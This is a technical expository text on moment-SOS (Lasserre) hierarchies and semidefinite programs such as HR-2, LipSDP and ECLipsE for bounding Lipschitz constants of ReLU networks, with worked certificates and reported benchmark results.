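Suppose we want to maximise a polynomial p over the set K of points x where g_1(x) ≥ 0, …, g_m(x) ≥ 0 for some polynomials g_j. Instead of choosing a point in K, we can choose a probability distribution on K and maximise the average of p, written E[p]. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Magron and Wang, 2022) shows that the optimum stays the same. The average cannot exceed the maximum of p on K, and a distribution concentrated on one maximiser attains it.

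This makes the objective linear, because E[p] is a weighted sum of the averages of p's monomials, which are moments of the distribution. The constraints are now the difficult part, since not every list of numbers is a list of moments. Any list of moments satisfies two conditions. For every polynomial q, the average E[q²] is at least 0, because a square is never negative. The average E[g_j q²] is also at least 0, because g_j is nonnegative on K.

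Level r of the hierarchy imposes these conditions for every q up to a certain degree. It has one variable for each monomial of degree at most 2r and arranges these variables in a moment matrix M, with one row and one column for each monomial of degree at most r. The entry in row a and column b is the variable for ab. If the vector c lists the coefficients of q, then E[q²] = cᵀMc, so E[q²] ≥ 0 for all q of degree at most r exactly when M has no negative eigenvalues. Each constraint g_j has a similar localising matrix with entries E[g_j ab], where the degrees of a and b are lower so that g_j ab has degree at most 2r. All the entries are linear in the variables, so level r is a semidefinite program.

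Numbers that satisfy these conditions are pseudo-moments. The moments of every real distribution on K are among them, so the optimum of the program is an upper bound on p. Some pseudo-moments come from no distribution at all. Take the square 0 ≤ x_1, x_2 ≤ 1, described by x_1 − x_1² ≥ 0 and x_2 − x_2² ≥ 0, and let p = −x_1x_2. The true maximum is 0. Level 1 accepts the values

E[x_1] = E[x_2] = E[x_1²] = E[x_2²] = 1/4 and E[x_1x_2] = −1/8,

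and so its bound is at least 1/8, even though x_1x_2 cannot have a negative average on this square.

### Putinar's certificate

The dual of each level is a search for a certificate of the form

λ − p = σ_0 + σ_1 g_1 + … + σ_m g_m,

where every σ_j is a sum of squares of polynomials. The right-hand side is nonnegative on K, so p is at most λ there. At level r, every term on the right has degree at most 2r. A polynomial of degree 2r is a sum of squares exactly when it equals vᵀGv, where v lists the monomials of degree at most r and G has no negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients on both sides gives linear equations in λ and the entries of these matrices.

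For the example on the square, Magron and Wang give the certificate

1/8 + x_1x_2 = ½(x_1 + x_2 − ½)² + ½(x_1 − x_1²) + ½(x_2 − x_2²).

It proves that −x_1x_2 is at most 1/8, so 1/8 is exactly the level-1 bound.

In 1993 Mihai Putinar proved that every polynomial that is strictly positive on K has a certificate of this form, provided K's description satisfies the Archimedean condition. The condition is that N − ‖x‖² has such a certificate for some number N, where ‖x‖ is the l2 norm. This is slightly stronger than requiring K to be bounded. If we know a number N such that ‖x‖² ≤ N everywhere on K, we can satisfy the condition by adding N − ‖x‖² ≥ 0 to the constraints, which leaves K unchanged. The box −1 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 already satisfies the condition when it is described by the constraints 1 − x_i² ≥ 0, because they add up to n − ‖x‖² ≥ 0.

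The convergence theorem follows by the same argument as for Krivine's certificates. Under the Archimedean condition, the bounds never increase from one level to the next and converge to the maximum of p over K.

Krivine's certificates, behind the linear programs of Latorre and colleagues, multiply constraints together but use only constants as coefficients. Putinar's multiply each constraint by a sum of squares but never multiply two constraints. In the example, x_1x_2 is a product of the constraints x_1 ≥ 0 and x_2 ≥ 0, so Krivine's method proves at degree 2 that it is nonnegative. Putinar's certificates can prove x_1x_2 ≥ −ε for every positive ε, but never x_1x_2 ≥ 0. To see why, suppose that

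x_1x_2 = σ_0 + σ_1(x_1 − x_1²) + σ_2(x_2 − x_2²).

The left side has no constant or linear terms, so all three sums of squares must be zero at the origin, which means they have no terms of degree below 2. All the quadratic terms on the right therefore come from σ_0, and their sum is never negative, but x_1x_2 is negative at (1, −1).

### When every variable is a sign

Norm-gradient polynomials avoid this problem because they reach their maximum at a corner of the box. We can therefore replace each inequality x_i² ≤ 1 with the equation x_i² = 1. The multiplier of an equation can be any polynomial, positive or negative. In practice, we replace every x_i² with 1, so the moment matrix needs rows only for products of distinct variables.

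With this change, the hierarchy reaches the exact maximum after finitely many levels. Baldi and Slot (2023), in *Degree bounds for Putinar's Positivstellensatz on the hypercube*, note that this holds for any finite set described by polynomial equations. For n signs, level n is always enough. To see why, suppose λ − p is nonnegative at all 2^n corners. Any function on the corners agrees there with a polynomial of degree at most n, so some such polynomial q equals the square root of λ − p at every corner. Then λ − p = q² on the corners, which is a certificate of level n.

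The moment matrix at level n has 2^n rows, so solving that program is no easier than checking every corner. For networks, the important question is how tight the level 2 bound is.

### Network A at level 2

With slopes written as u_j = (1 + s_j)/2, Network A's polynomial is ½(2t_1 + S), where

S = t_1s_1 + t_1s_2 + t_2s_1 − t_2s_2.

For actual signs, S is at most 2, but level 1 allows 2√2.

Level 2 adds rows for products of two variables. Consider the rows for 1 and for the four products in S. Let a = E[s_1s_2], b = E[t_1t_2] and c = E[t_1t_2s_1s_2]. Since squares equal 1, this part of the moment matrix is

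| | 1 | t_1s_1 | t_1s_2 | t_2s_1 | t_2s_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | E[t_1s_1] | E[t_1s_2] | E[t_2s_1] | E[t_2s_2] |
| t_1s_1 | E[t_1s_1] | 1 | a | b | c |
| t_1s_2 | E[t_1s_2] | a | 1 | c | b |
| t_2s_1 | E[t_2s_1] | b | c | 1 | a |
| t_2s_2 | E[t_2s_2] | c | b | a | 1 |

Now take q = 2 − S. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so E[q²] = 4 − 4E[S] + E[S²] must be at least 0. The four diagonal entries contribute 4 to E[S²]. The other terms cancel, because each of a, b and c appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so E[S²] = 4. Hence 8 − 4E[S] ≥ 0, or E[S] ≤ 2. For the level-1 solution, 8 − 4E[S] is about −3.3, whatever values we choose for a, b and c.

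As t_1 is at most 1, the bound for Network A is now ½(2 + 2) = 2, the true constant. In the form of a certificate,

2 − ½(2t_1 + S) = ½(1 − t_1)² + ⅛(2 − S)²

whenever all the variables are signs.

Level 2 also repairs the three-layer example F(x) = |h_1 + h_2| + |h_1 − h_2|, with h_1 = h_2 = |x|, for which the relaxation with product variables gave 4 instead of 2. Its polynomial is tS, where S now contains the slope differences of the two hidden layers in place of t_1, t_2, s_1 and s_2. If we treat t and these four differences as signs, S² is again 4, so

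2 − tS = ¼(2t − S)².

Both t and S have degree at most 2, so this is a level-2 certificate. No lower level can express it, since tS has degree 3.

### How fast the bounds converge

For general polynomials on the box [−1, 1]^n, Baldi and Slot proved that the error at level r is at most a constant divided by r. They also showed that for the polynomial (1 − x_1²)(1 − x_2²), the error shrinks no faster than 1/r⁸. Like x_1x_2 on the unit square, this polynomial is a product of two constraints. Allowing products of constraints in the certificate makes this example trivial and gives a rate of 1/r² in general, but the box has 2^n such products.

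Gribling, de Klerk and Vera (2026), in *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube*, improved the upper bound on the error from 1/r to (log r)³/r², up to a constant. Their earlier paper, *Revisiting the convergence rate of the Lasserre hierarchy for polynomial optimization* (2025), had shown that this kind of proof cannot give a rate better than 1/r². They expect 1/r² to be the true rate on the box, but the slowest known example there is still the one with 1/r⁸. With a single variable, the true rate is known. *Convergence rate of the moment-SOS hierarchy for univariate polynomial optimization* (Henrion and Safey El Din, 2026) proves a rate of 1/r² for every bounded set described by polynomial inequalities and gives an example whose error is exactly 1/(2r(r − 1)).

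These theorems help little in choosing a level for a network. The result of Gribling and colleagues requires a level r with r/log_2 r at least 540n²d², where n is the number of variables and d is the degree of the polynomial. The norm-gradient polynomial of a two-layer network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 884 variables and degree 2, so the guarantee applies only from about level 60 billion. If we treat the variables as signs, the hierarchy is already exact at level 884.

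### An exact encoding of ReLU

However high the level, a hierarchy built on free slopes cannot go below the box bound. Chen and colleagues removed this limit by describing both ReLU and its slope with polynomial constraints. A number y equals max(0, z) exactly when

y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ z and y ≥ 0.

The equation makes y either 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. For the slope u, the constraints are

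u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)z ≥ 0.

The equation makes u either 0 or 1. The factor u − ½ is then −½ or ½, so the inequality forces u = 1 when z is positive and u = 0 when z is negative. At z = 0, u can take either value. Earlier work had used the constraints for ReLU itself, but the constraints for its slope were new.

The full problem is to maximise the norm-gradient polynomial over t, all the slopes, the input x and the outputs of the hidden units. Every unit must satisfy its slope constraints, every hidden output that feeds a later layer must satisfy the ReLU constraints, and x must stay in a given region. A two-layer network needs only the slope constraints and the limits on x and t. The convergence theorem requires the region for x to be bounded.

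The maximum of this problem equals the Lipschitz constant for networks in general position, but it can exceed the constant for other networks because both slopes are allowed at zero.

The exact encoding also works only for activations that polynomials can describe, which rules out ELU because it contains an exponential. Free slopes work for any activation whose slope has known bounds.

### Network B on an interval

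The box bound for Network B, max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1), is still 2 on the interval from −2 to 1. With free slopes, every level of the hierarchy also gives 2, because Shor's relaxation already does.

The exact encoding adds the constraints

(u_1 − ½)x ≥ 0, (u_2 − ½)(−x − 1) ≥ 0 and (1 − x)(x + 2) ≥ 0,

and requires each slope to be 0 or 1. If both slopes were 1, then x and −x − 1 would both be nonnegative, and so would their sum, which is −1. At most one unit is therefore on, the maximum of t(u_1 + u_2) is 1, and the hierarchy converges to the true constant.

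Level 2 already reaches it. The key is the identity

1 − u_1 − u_2 = 2(u_1 + u_2 − 1)² · [(u_1 − ½)x + (u_2 − ½)(−x − 1)],

which we can check for each choice of slopes. If exactly one is 1, both sides are 0. If both are 0, the bracket is ½ and both sides are 1. If both are 1, the bracket is −½ and both sides are −1. The right-hand side is a square times a sum of constraints, so the identity proves that u_1 + u_2 ≤ 1. To finish, we write

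1 − t(u_1 + u_2) = (1 − u_1 − u_2) + u_1(1 − t) + u_2(1 − t)

and note that u_j(1 − t) = ½(u_j(1 − t))² when u_j is 0 or 1 and t is a sign. No term has degree above 4.

Level 1 gives a much worse bound because it has no multipliers such as (u_1 + u_2 − 1)² and imposes each sign constraint only on average. Its optimum is 1 + √0.9, or about 1.95, with both slopes averaging 0.974. A small variation in the slopes, correlated with a large variation in x, is enough to satisfy the averaged constraints. A longer interval allows a larger variation in x, so the level-1 bound moves even closer to 2.

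### The size of level 2

With v variables, the moment matrix at level r has C(v + r, r) rows. The exact problem for a two-layer network with d inputs and n hidden units has v = 2d + n variables, namely x, t and the slopes.

| Network | Variables | Rows at level 1 | Rows at level 2 | Rows at level 2 for one slope and all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 6 | 7 | 28 | 10 |
| 80 inputs, 80 hidden units | 240 | 241 | 29,161 | 3,403 |
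| 784 inputs, 500 hidden units | 2,068 | 2,069 | 2,141,415 | 309,291 |

In 2020 Chen and colleagues wrote that no semidefinite solver could handle matrices with around 10,000 rows. Under that limit, full level 2 is possible for at most about 140 variables, or 46 inputs and 46 hidden units. For the largest network in the table, just storing the moment matrix at eight bytes per entry would take 37 terabytes.

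The hierarchy has a sparse version that divides the variables into groups, as LiPopt does, and uses a smaller moment matrix for each group. It still converges if the groups have the running intersection property. But every constraint has to fit into one group, and the constraint (u_j − ½)(w_j·x + b_j) ≥ 0 involves every input that feeds unit j. In a fully connected layer, a group therefore contains at least one slope and all the inputs. The last column of the table gives the size of its matrix. For images, each of the 500 hidden units needs a matrix with 309,291 rows, and these groups don't include the objective's products of t with the slopes.

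### A partial second level

Chen and colleagues observed that only the dependence of each unit on all the inputs breaks the sparsity, and that this dependence is linear. Their method, HR-2, treats it at level 1 of the hierarchy and the rest of the problem at level 2. For a two-layer network, the method works as follows.

1. Introduce a variable z_j for the input of each hidden unit, with the equation z_j = w_j·x + b_j. The sign constraint becomes (u_j − ½)z_j ≥ 0, which involves only two variables.
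2. Group each input coordinate x_i with the matching t_i, and each slope u_j with z_j.
3. Impose level 2 on every group. With two variables, the moment matrix has six rows and each localising matrix has three.
4. Impose level 1 on all the variables together. This large matrix connects the groups and contains the products t_i u_j that the objective needs.
5. Impose the equations from the first step only on average, by requiring that z_j − w_j·x − b_j has mean 0 and that its square has mean 0.

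For 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the large matrix has 2,569 rows, and there are 1,284 small matrices. The bound is valid because the moments of any real solution satisfy all these conditions. It is never worse than the level-1 bound.

A real random variable whose mean square is 0 equals 0 with probability one. Chen and colleagues use this to argue that the averaged equations lose nothing as the order of the method grows. Their argument assumes that in the limit the pseudo-moments come from a single distribution over all the variables. This assumption can fail, as it does for Network B.

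On the interval from −2 to 1, HR-2 gives 1.8 for Network B. It improves on level 1 because multiplying the sign constraint by u_j² shows that E[u_j z_j] ≥ 0. It does not reach 1 because the multiplier (u_1 + u_2 − 1)² mixes variables from two groups. Going to a higher order within the groups doesn't help, since the optimal pseudo-moments already come from real distributions there:

- for each unit, u_j = 1 and z_j = 0 with probability 0.9, and u_j = 0 and z_j = −5 with probability 0.1;
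- x is −2 or 1 with equal probability, and t = 1.

The first unit's input, z_1, should equal x, but z_1 takes the value −5 and x never does. The method cannot detect this because it compares the two only through their means and second moments. Both have mean −0.5 and second moment 2.5.

| Relaxation for Network B, −2 ≤ x ≤ 1 | Bound |
|---|---|
| Free slopes, every level | 2 |
| Exact encoding, level 1 | 1.95 |
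| Exact encoding, HR-2 | 1.80 |
| Exact encoding, level 2 | 1 |

With three layers, the objective contains products t_i u_j u′_k of three variables, which do not appear in the large level-1 matrix. A new variable for each product u_j u′_k would add 10,000 variables for two hidden layers of 100 units. Chen and colleagues instead add a small matrix for each triple, with rows 1, t_i and u_j u′_k, because the entry for t_i and u_j u′_k is the missing moment. A network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 units has 16,000 of these matrices. Chen and colleagues also describe a version with ten larger matrices, each with 81 rows. HR-1, a less demanding variant, keeps these matrices but imposes the ReLU and slope constraints only on average.

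### Results

Chen and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In their random networks, the nonzero weights formed a band around the diagonal of the weight matrix, and a parameter s set the band's width. The table gives l-infinity bounds for single networks, with solver times in brackets. The semidefinite method is HR-2 for two layers and HR-1 for three, and the linear programs come from LiPopt.

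| Network | s | Largest sampled norm | HR-2 or HR-1 | Linear program, degree 3 | Linear program, degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 80 inputs, 80 units | 20 | 1.05 | 1.45 (3.1 s) | 1.55 (2.4 s) | 1.43 (128 s) |
| | 40 | 1.56 | 2.05 (7.8 s) | 2.86 (10.4 s) | out of memory |
| | 80 | 1.86 | 2.68 (9.8 s) | 4.68 (71.5 s) | out of memory |
| Three layers, 40 inputs, 40 and 10 units | 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 (271 s) | 0.56 (3.8 s) | 0.29 (322 s) |
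| | 40 | 0.48 | 1.16 (166 s) | 1.68 (4.8 s) | 0.85 (7.8 h) |
| | 80 | 0.62 | 2.05 (174 s) | 3.57 (6.3 s) | out of memory |

On the densest two-layer network, HR-2's bound was 44% above the sampled norm, while the linear program's was 152% above it. HR-2 was also seven times as fast. The advantage is less clear for three layers, where HR-1 gave tighter bounds than the degree-3 program but took much longer. At s = 40, HR-1's bound of 1.16 was also at least 36% too high, since the degree-4 program gives an upper bound of 0.85 on the constant.

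The exact encoding probably contributed little to the two-layer results. These bounds are meant to be global, but inputs are limited to between −10 and 10 for numerical reasons. With 80 inputs and 80 hidden units, the random weight vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so the box bound equals the true global constant. Chen and colleagues found that Shor's relaxation of the exact problem gave nearly the same global bounds as HR-2 on these networks. The improvement over the linear program therefore comes mostly from using semidefinite constraints. For inputs within 0.1 of a given point, where fewer activation patterns can occur, HR-2 was clearly tighter than Shor's relaxation once s exceeded 40.

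They also applied HR-2 to the digit classifier that Raghunathan and colleagues had trained for their certified defence, a fully connected two-layer network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units. The degree-3 linear program ran out of memory on this network.

| Region | Largest sampled norm | HR-2 | Shor's relaxation of the exact problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 9.69 | 14.56 (3.4 h) | 17.85 (48 min) |
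| Local | 8.20 | 12.70 (5.7 h) | 16.07 (70 min) |

HR-2 lowered the bound by about a fifth and took four to five times as long. These times are for a single output, so computing separate bounds for thousands of test images is impractical. Chen and colleagues instead computed one bound for each of the 45 pairs of digits, over a box large enough to contain every image and all the changes they considered. The bounds lie between 7.36 and 10.23.

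With these 45 numbers, they certified that 67.6% of the 10,000 test images keep their predicted label under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 90.2% under any change of up to 0.05. Raghunathan and colleagues had certified 65% for the same network at 0.1, and they credit the exact encoding for the difference. But their 67.6% includes incorrect predictions that cannot change, while the 65% corresponds to an upper bound on the test error and so includes only correct ones. This may explain part of the difference.

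### Between level 1 and level 2

HR-2 chooses its groups from the structure of the network. *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this idea. The method starts from one level of the hierarchy and adds part of the next level for selected subsets of the variables. The user chooses the size and number of subsets based on the available memory. Starting from level 1, the method improved on Shor's relaxation for Lipschitz constant, robustness certification and Max-Cut problems where full level 2 was intractable.

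Another way to shrink the matrices is to check which monomials occur in the problem, rather than which variables occur together, and discard the entries the problem does not need. Magron and Wang report that combining both kinds of sparsity can handle power-grid problems with tens of thousands of variables and constraints. In a power grid, each equation involves only one node and its neighbours. Convolutional layers and heavily pruned networks have a similar structure, but in a fully connected layer every unit depends on every input. For fully connected networks, the largest example in their book is still the digit classifier with 500 hidden units.

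## Semidefinite bounds from comparing two inputs

Lasserre hierarchy programs grow quickly with depth because the gradient contains products of slopes from every hidden layer. We can avoid these products by comparing two inputs instead of forming the gradient. We follow the difference between the inputs through the network and write constraints on how each activation can change it. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds the l2 Lipschitz constant.

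### One inequality per unit

An activation σ is slope-restricted to the interval from α to β if the line through any two points on its graph has a slope in that interval:

α ≤ (σ(b) − σ(a))/(b − a) ≤ β for all a ≠ b.

For ReLU and tanh, the slope bounds are α = 0 and β = 1. If a ReLU's input rises from −1 to 3, its output rises from 0 to 3, so the line between those two points has slope 0.75. The definition also covers pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the ReLU's kink at zero, so it doesn't matter what slope the software assigns there.

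Let Δz be the change in a unit's input between the two network inputs, and Δh the change in its output. If Δz is positive, Δh lies between αΔz and βΔz. If Δz is negative, the order reverses. In both cases

(Δh − αΔz)(βΔz − Δh) ≥ 0.

The inequality holds exactly when Δh = uΔz for some u between α and β, so it is equivalent to the slope restriction. For ReLU, where α = 0 and β = 1, it becomes Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

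### The matrix inequality for two layers

Consider a two-layer network whose activation function has slopes between 0 and 1, and two inputs to it that differ by Δx. The input to hidden unit j, which has incoming weights w_j, changes by Δz_j = w_j·Δx. The biases cancel because they are the same for both network inputs. The output changes by Δf = W_2Δh, where Δh is the change in the hidden units' outputs.

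To prove that √ρ bounds the Lipschitz constant, we need (Δf)² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖². We give each unit a multiplier λ_j ≥ 0 and look for values that satisfy

ρ‖Δx‖² − (Δf)² ≥ 2 Σ λ_j Δh_j(Δz_j − Δh_j)

for all vectors Δx and Δh, including those the network cannot produce. For the ones it can produce, the right-hand side is nonnegative and the bound follows. Control theorists call this way of combining inequalities the S-procedure.

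Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic form in Δx and Δh. If T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, the matrix of this form is

| | Δx | Δh |
|---|---|---|
| Δx | ρI | −W_1ᵀT |
| Δh | −TW_1 | 2T − W_2ᵀW_2 |

The quadratic form is nonnegative for all vectors exactly when this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Its entries are linear in ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program.

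For Network A, max(0, x_1 + x_2) + max(0, x_1 − x_2), the values ρ = 4 and λ_1 = λ_2 = 2 work. The certificate is

4‖Δx‖² − (Δf)² = 4Δh_1(Δz_1 − Δh_1) + 4Δh_2(Δz_2 − Δh_2) + 2(Δz_1 − Δh_1)² + 2(Δz_2 − Δh_2)² + (Δh_1 − Δh_2)².

One can check it by expanding the right-hand side and using Δz_1² + Δz_2² = 2‖Δx‖². No term on the right can be negative, so the l2 constant is at most 2, and this bound is exact.

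For Network B, max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1), LipSDP gives 2 although the true constant is 1. The changes Δh_1 = Δx and Δh_2 = −Δx satisfy both units' inequalities and give Δf = 2Δx. With the bias −1, the two units are never on at once, but the bias cancels when two inputs are compared, so the inequalities don't include it. Kuang and colleagues construct two-layer networks in which changing only the biases can vary the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to the width. They argue that the error from ignoring biases can compound from layer to layer.

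### How LipSDP relates to the box bound

Each inequality is equivalent to Δh = uΔz for some allowed slope u, so maximising |Δf| subject to these inequalities and ‖Δx‖ ≤ 1 gives the l2 box bound for networks of any depth. LipSDP relaxes this maximisation, so its bound is never below the box bound.

For two-layer networks, Wang and colleagues prove that LipSDP with one multiplier per unit is the dual of the l2 relaxation that replaces signs with unit vectors. The two programs have the same optimum, so the relaxation's guaranteed factor of 1.253 also holds for LipSDP. Their experiments agree with this result.

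| Method | Facts about the network it uses | Main norm | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First semidefinite relaxation | weights, slope ranges | l-infinity | needs product variables beyond two layers |
| LiPopt's linear programs | weights, slope ranges, missing connections | l-infinity | degree at least the number of layers |
| HR-2 | weights, biases, region of inputs | l-infinity | extra matrices for products of slopes |
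| LipSDP | weights, slope ranges | l2 | one more block of rows per hidden layer |

Fazlyab and colleagues judged tightness by comparing their bounds with ‖W_K … W_1‖, which they call a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For ReLU networks, this is the gradient norm when every unit is on, but there may be no input that turns them all on. In Network B, this norm equals 2, twice the true constant. The norm is a lower bound on the box bound, so a LipSDP value close to it shows only that the relaxation has added little to the box bound.

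### Fewer and more multipliers

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per hidden unit, as above. LipSDP-Layer uses the same multiplier for all the units in a layer. This version is still at least as good as the product of the layers' l2 norms, because

2Δh(Δz − Δh) + (Δz − Δh)² = Δz² − Δh²,

so its inequalities imply that no ReLU layer lengthens a change.

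Sharing multipliers can loosen the bound by an amount that depends on how the weights are scaled. The earlier rescaling of Network A multiplies the first row of W_1 by 10 and divides the matching output weight by 10. LipSDP-Neuron still gives 2, because dividing that unit's multiplier by 100 compensates for the rescaling. LipSDP-Layer gives about 7.85, and the product of the l2 norms is 14.2.

LipSDP-Network, the most general version, adds a multiplier for every pair of units. It assumes that any two units i and j with the same activation satisfy

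(Δh_i − Δh_j)((Δz_i − Δz_j) − (Δh_i − Δh_j)) ≥ 0.

This is false, as Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed with two ReLU units. Let the first unit's input rise from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. Then Δz = (1.5, 1) and Δh = (0, 1), and the left-hand side is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. How Δh depends on Δz is determined by where the unit's input starts, so two units can share an activation and still respond differently to the same change. (Pauli and colleagues include a factor of 2 and print the result as −2. It should be −3, but only the sign matters.)

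The error can produce false certificates. Pauli and colleagues consider the two-layer network

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which approximates a cosine and has a slope of about −0.93 near x = 1. Its two units always receive the same Δz, so the terms with Δz cancel in the pair inequality. LipSDP-Network then accepts every positive ρ, however small, and so "proves" that the function is constant.

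The corrected theorem allows only diagonal T, which leaves LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer valid. Later work, such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025), uses the diagonal form for this reason. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that LipSDP-Network's bounds almost matched their lower bound, but this is no longer evidence of accuracy because those values may not be upper bounds.

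### From l2 to l-infinity

If no coordinate of Δx exceeds ε in absolute value, the l2 norm of Δx is at most √d · ε. Multiplying an l2 bound by √d therefore gives an l-infinity bound. For Network A, this gives 2√2 ≈ 2.83, while the true l-infinity constant is 2.

How much this conversion loosens the bound depends on the gradient. For f(x) = x_1 + … + x_d, the l2 constant is √d and the l-infinity constant is d, so the conversion is exact. For f(x) = x_1, both constants are 1 and the converted bound is too high by a factor of √d, which is 28 for an image with 784 pixels.

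The converted bound is moderately looser than the direct l-infinity relaxation on Wang and colleagues' two-layer digit classifiers, although they call it loose and not useful in practice. Across their five widths, it is between 22% and 33% above the direct bound. With 256 hidden units, for example, the l2 bound converts to 521, compared with 425 from the direct relaxation. The gap is far below its maximum, probably because the gradients of these classifiers spread over many pixels.

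A better approach is to build the l-infinity norm into the program. Fazlyab and colleagues note that LipSDP also works for weighted l2 norms, so we can replace ρ‖Δx‖² with τ_1Δx_1² + … + τ_dΔx_d² and minimise the sum of the τ_i. If every |Δx_i| is at most 1, then (Δf)² is at most the sum of the τ_i, and the square root of that sum is an l-infinity bound. Setting every τ_i to ρ gives the √d conversion, so the best choice of τ_i is never worse than that conversion. For Network A the best values are about 4.12 and 1.71, and the bound is √5.83 ≈ 2.41, the same as from the first semidefinite relaxation. Wang and colleagues use an equivalent program, with one multiplier per input coordinate, for GeoLIP's bounds on deeper networks.

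### Deeper networks

For a deeper network, we add up the inequalities from all the hidden layers. Layer k contributes

2Δh_kᵀT_k(W_kΔh_{k−1} − Δh_k),

where Δh_0 = Δx. Each term involves only two neighbouring layers, so no products of slopes appear. The matrix has one row per input and hidden unit, and its nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal and directly beside it. For 60 layers with 5 inputs and 100 units in each hidden layer, it has 5,905 rows.

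*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* correctly describes LipSDP's computational complexity as polynomial in depth, whereas Xu and Sivaranjani describe it as exponential. The polynomial is still steep. ul Abdeen and colleagues say that the semidefinite step in their LipSDP-based training method scales with the cube of the number of activations. In the original experiments, on a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, 82 seconds for 1,500 and nine times as long, 735 seconds, for 3,000.

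Fazlyab and colleagues handled deep networks by cutting them into pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. This let them bound a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. But at every cut, multiplying the bounds has the same weakness as multiplying layer norms.

Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this loss by using the pattern of zeros to replace the large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller, overlapping ones. The optimum stays the same, and the advantage over LipSDP increases with depth. However, the solver must still handle all the small constraints together, and their number grows with the number of layers.

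### One layer at a time

*ECLipsE* (2024) instead works through the network from input to output. To see how, we divide the matrix inequality by ρ, so that the input term becomes ‖Δx‖², and absorb the factor 1/ρ into the multipliers. The first layer's inequalities then imply that

‖Δx‖² ≥ Δh_1ᵀS_1Δh_1, where S_1 = 2T_1 − T_1W_1W_1ᵀT_1.

If S_1 has only positive eigenvalues, this describes an ellipsoid that contains every change an input change of size 1 can cause in the first hidden layer. Each later layer turns the previous ellipsoid into a new one:

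S_k = 2T_k − T_kW_kS_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀT_k.

The squared Lipschitz bound at the output is W_K S_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ. For Network A with both multipliers equal to ½, S_1 = ½I, so the ellipsoid is a disc of radius √2 and the squared bound is 4.

This decomposition is exact, because for given multipliers the large matrix inequality holds if and only if all the small ones do. ECLipsE can lose accuracy in choosing the multipliers, however, because it fixes them one layer at a time. At each layer it solves a small semidefinite program that makes the ellipsoid's image under the next weight matrix as small as possible, without considering the layers after that. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* says the resulting bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. The running time grows linearly with depth, and memory use does not grow with depth.

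ECLipsE-Fast uses one multiplier per layer, given by 1/‖W_kS_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀ‖. It needs no semidefinite solver, but its bounds are usually looser. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* offers other formulas that often give tighter bounds with a similar amount of computation.

In a 2024 conference paper, Zi Wang and others keep the whole problem together but solve it differently. Their method, EP-LipSDP, replaces the matrix constraint with a penalty on violating eigenvalues, so that gradient-based methods can minimise the objective with much less memory than a standard semidefinite solver needs. It has the same optimum as LipSDP, but the tests below suggest that the optimiser may not get close to it.

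### Tests on networks with up to 70 layers

Xu and Sivaranjani compared many of these methods in 2025 on random networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs. Their own method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, uses the local slope ranges described earlier. It gets these ranges with little extra computation, because the diagonal entries of W_kS_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀ are already squared Lipschitz bounds for the units in layer k. Its most accurate version solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, and its fastest version uses a formula instead.

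The smaller networks had 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 ReLU units, and each bound had a 10-minute time limit. LipSDP-Neuron and the accurate version of ECLipsE-Gen-Local gave some of the tightest bounds, and those from ECLipsE were somewhat looser. LipDiff, which implements the eigenvalue approach, gave the loosest.

The larger networks had 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 units, and the time limit was one hour. LipSDP exceeded the limit when run on whole networks, so Xu and Sivaranjani split them into 10-layer pieces and ran LipSDP on three processor cores. GeoLIP crashed on the smallest of these networks, and LipDiff returned values above the product of the layer norms. Xu and Sivaranjani call those values invalid, but they may still be correct upper bounds, even if they are too loose to be useful. The methods that use formulas took negligible time.

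ECLipsE, split LipSDP-Neuron and the more accurate versions of ECLipsE-Gen-Local usually gave similar bounds. But the accurate local bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than split LipSDP's bound in one 40-layer network, and more than 10⁹ times smaller in a 60-layer network. These ratios compare a local bound on a ball of radius 1 with a global bound, so they don't show that split LipSDP's bound was that far from the global Lipschitz constant.

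Smaller regions can make an even larger difference. For a 30-layer network with 128 units per layer, the product of the layer norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient norm at the centre of the region was 0.0015. The accurate version's bound fell sharply towards that norm once the radius shrank to 1/25.

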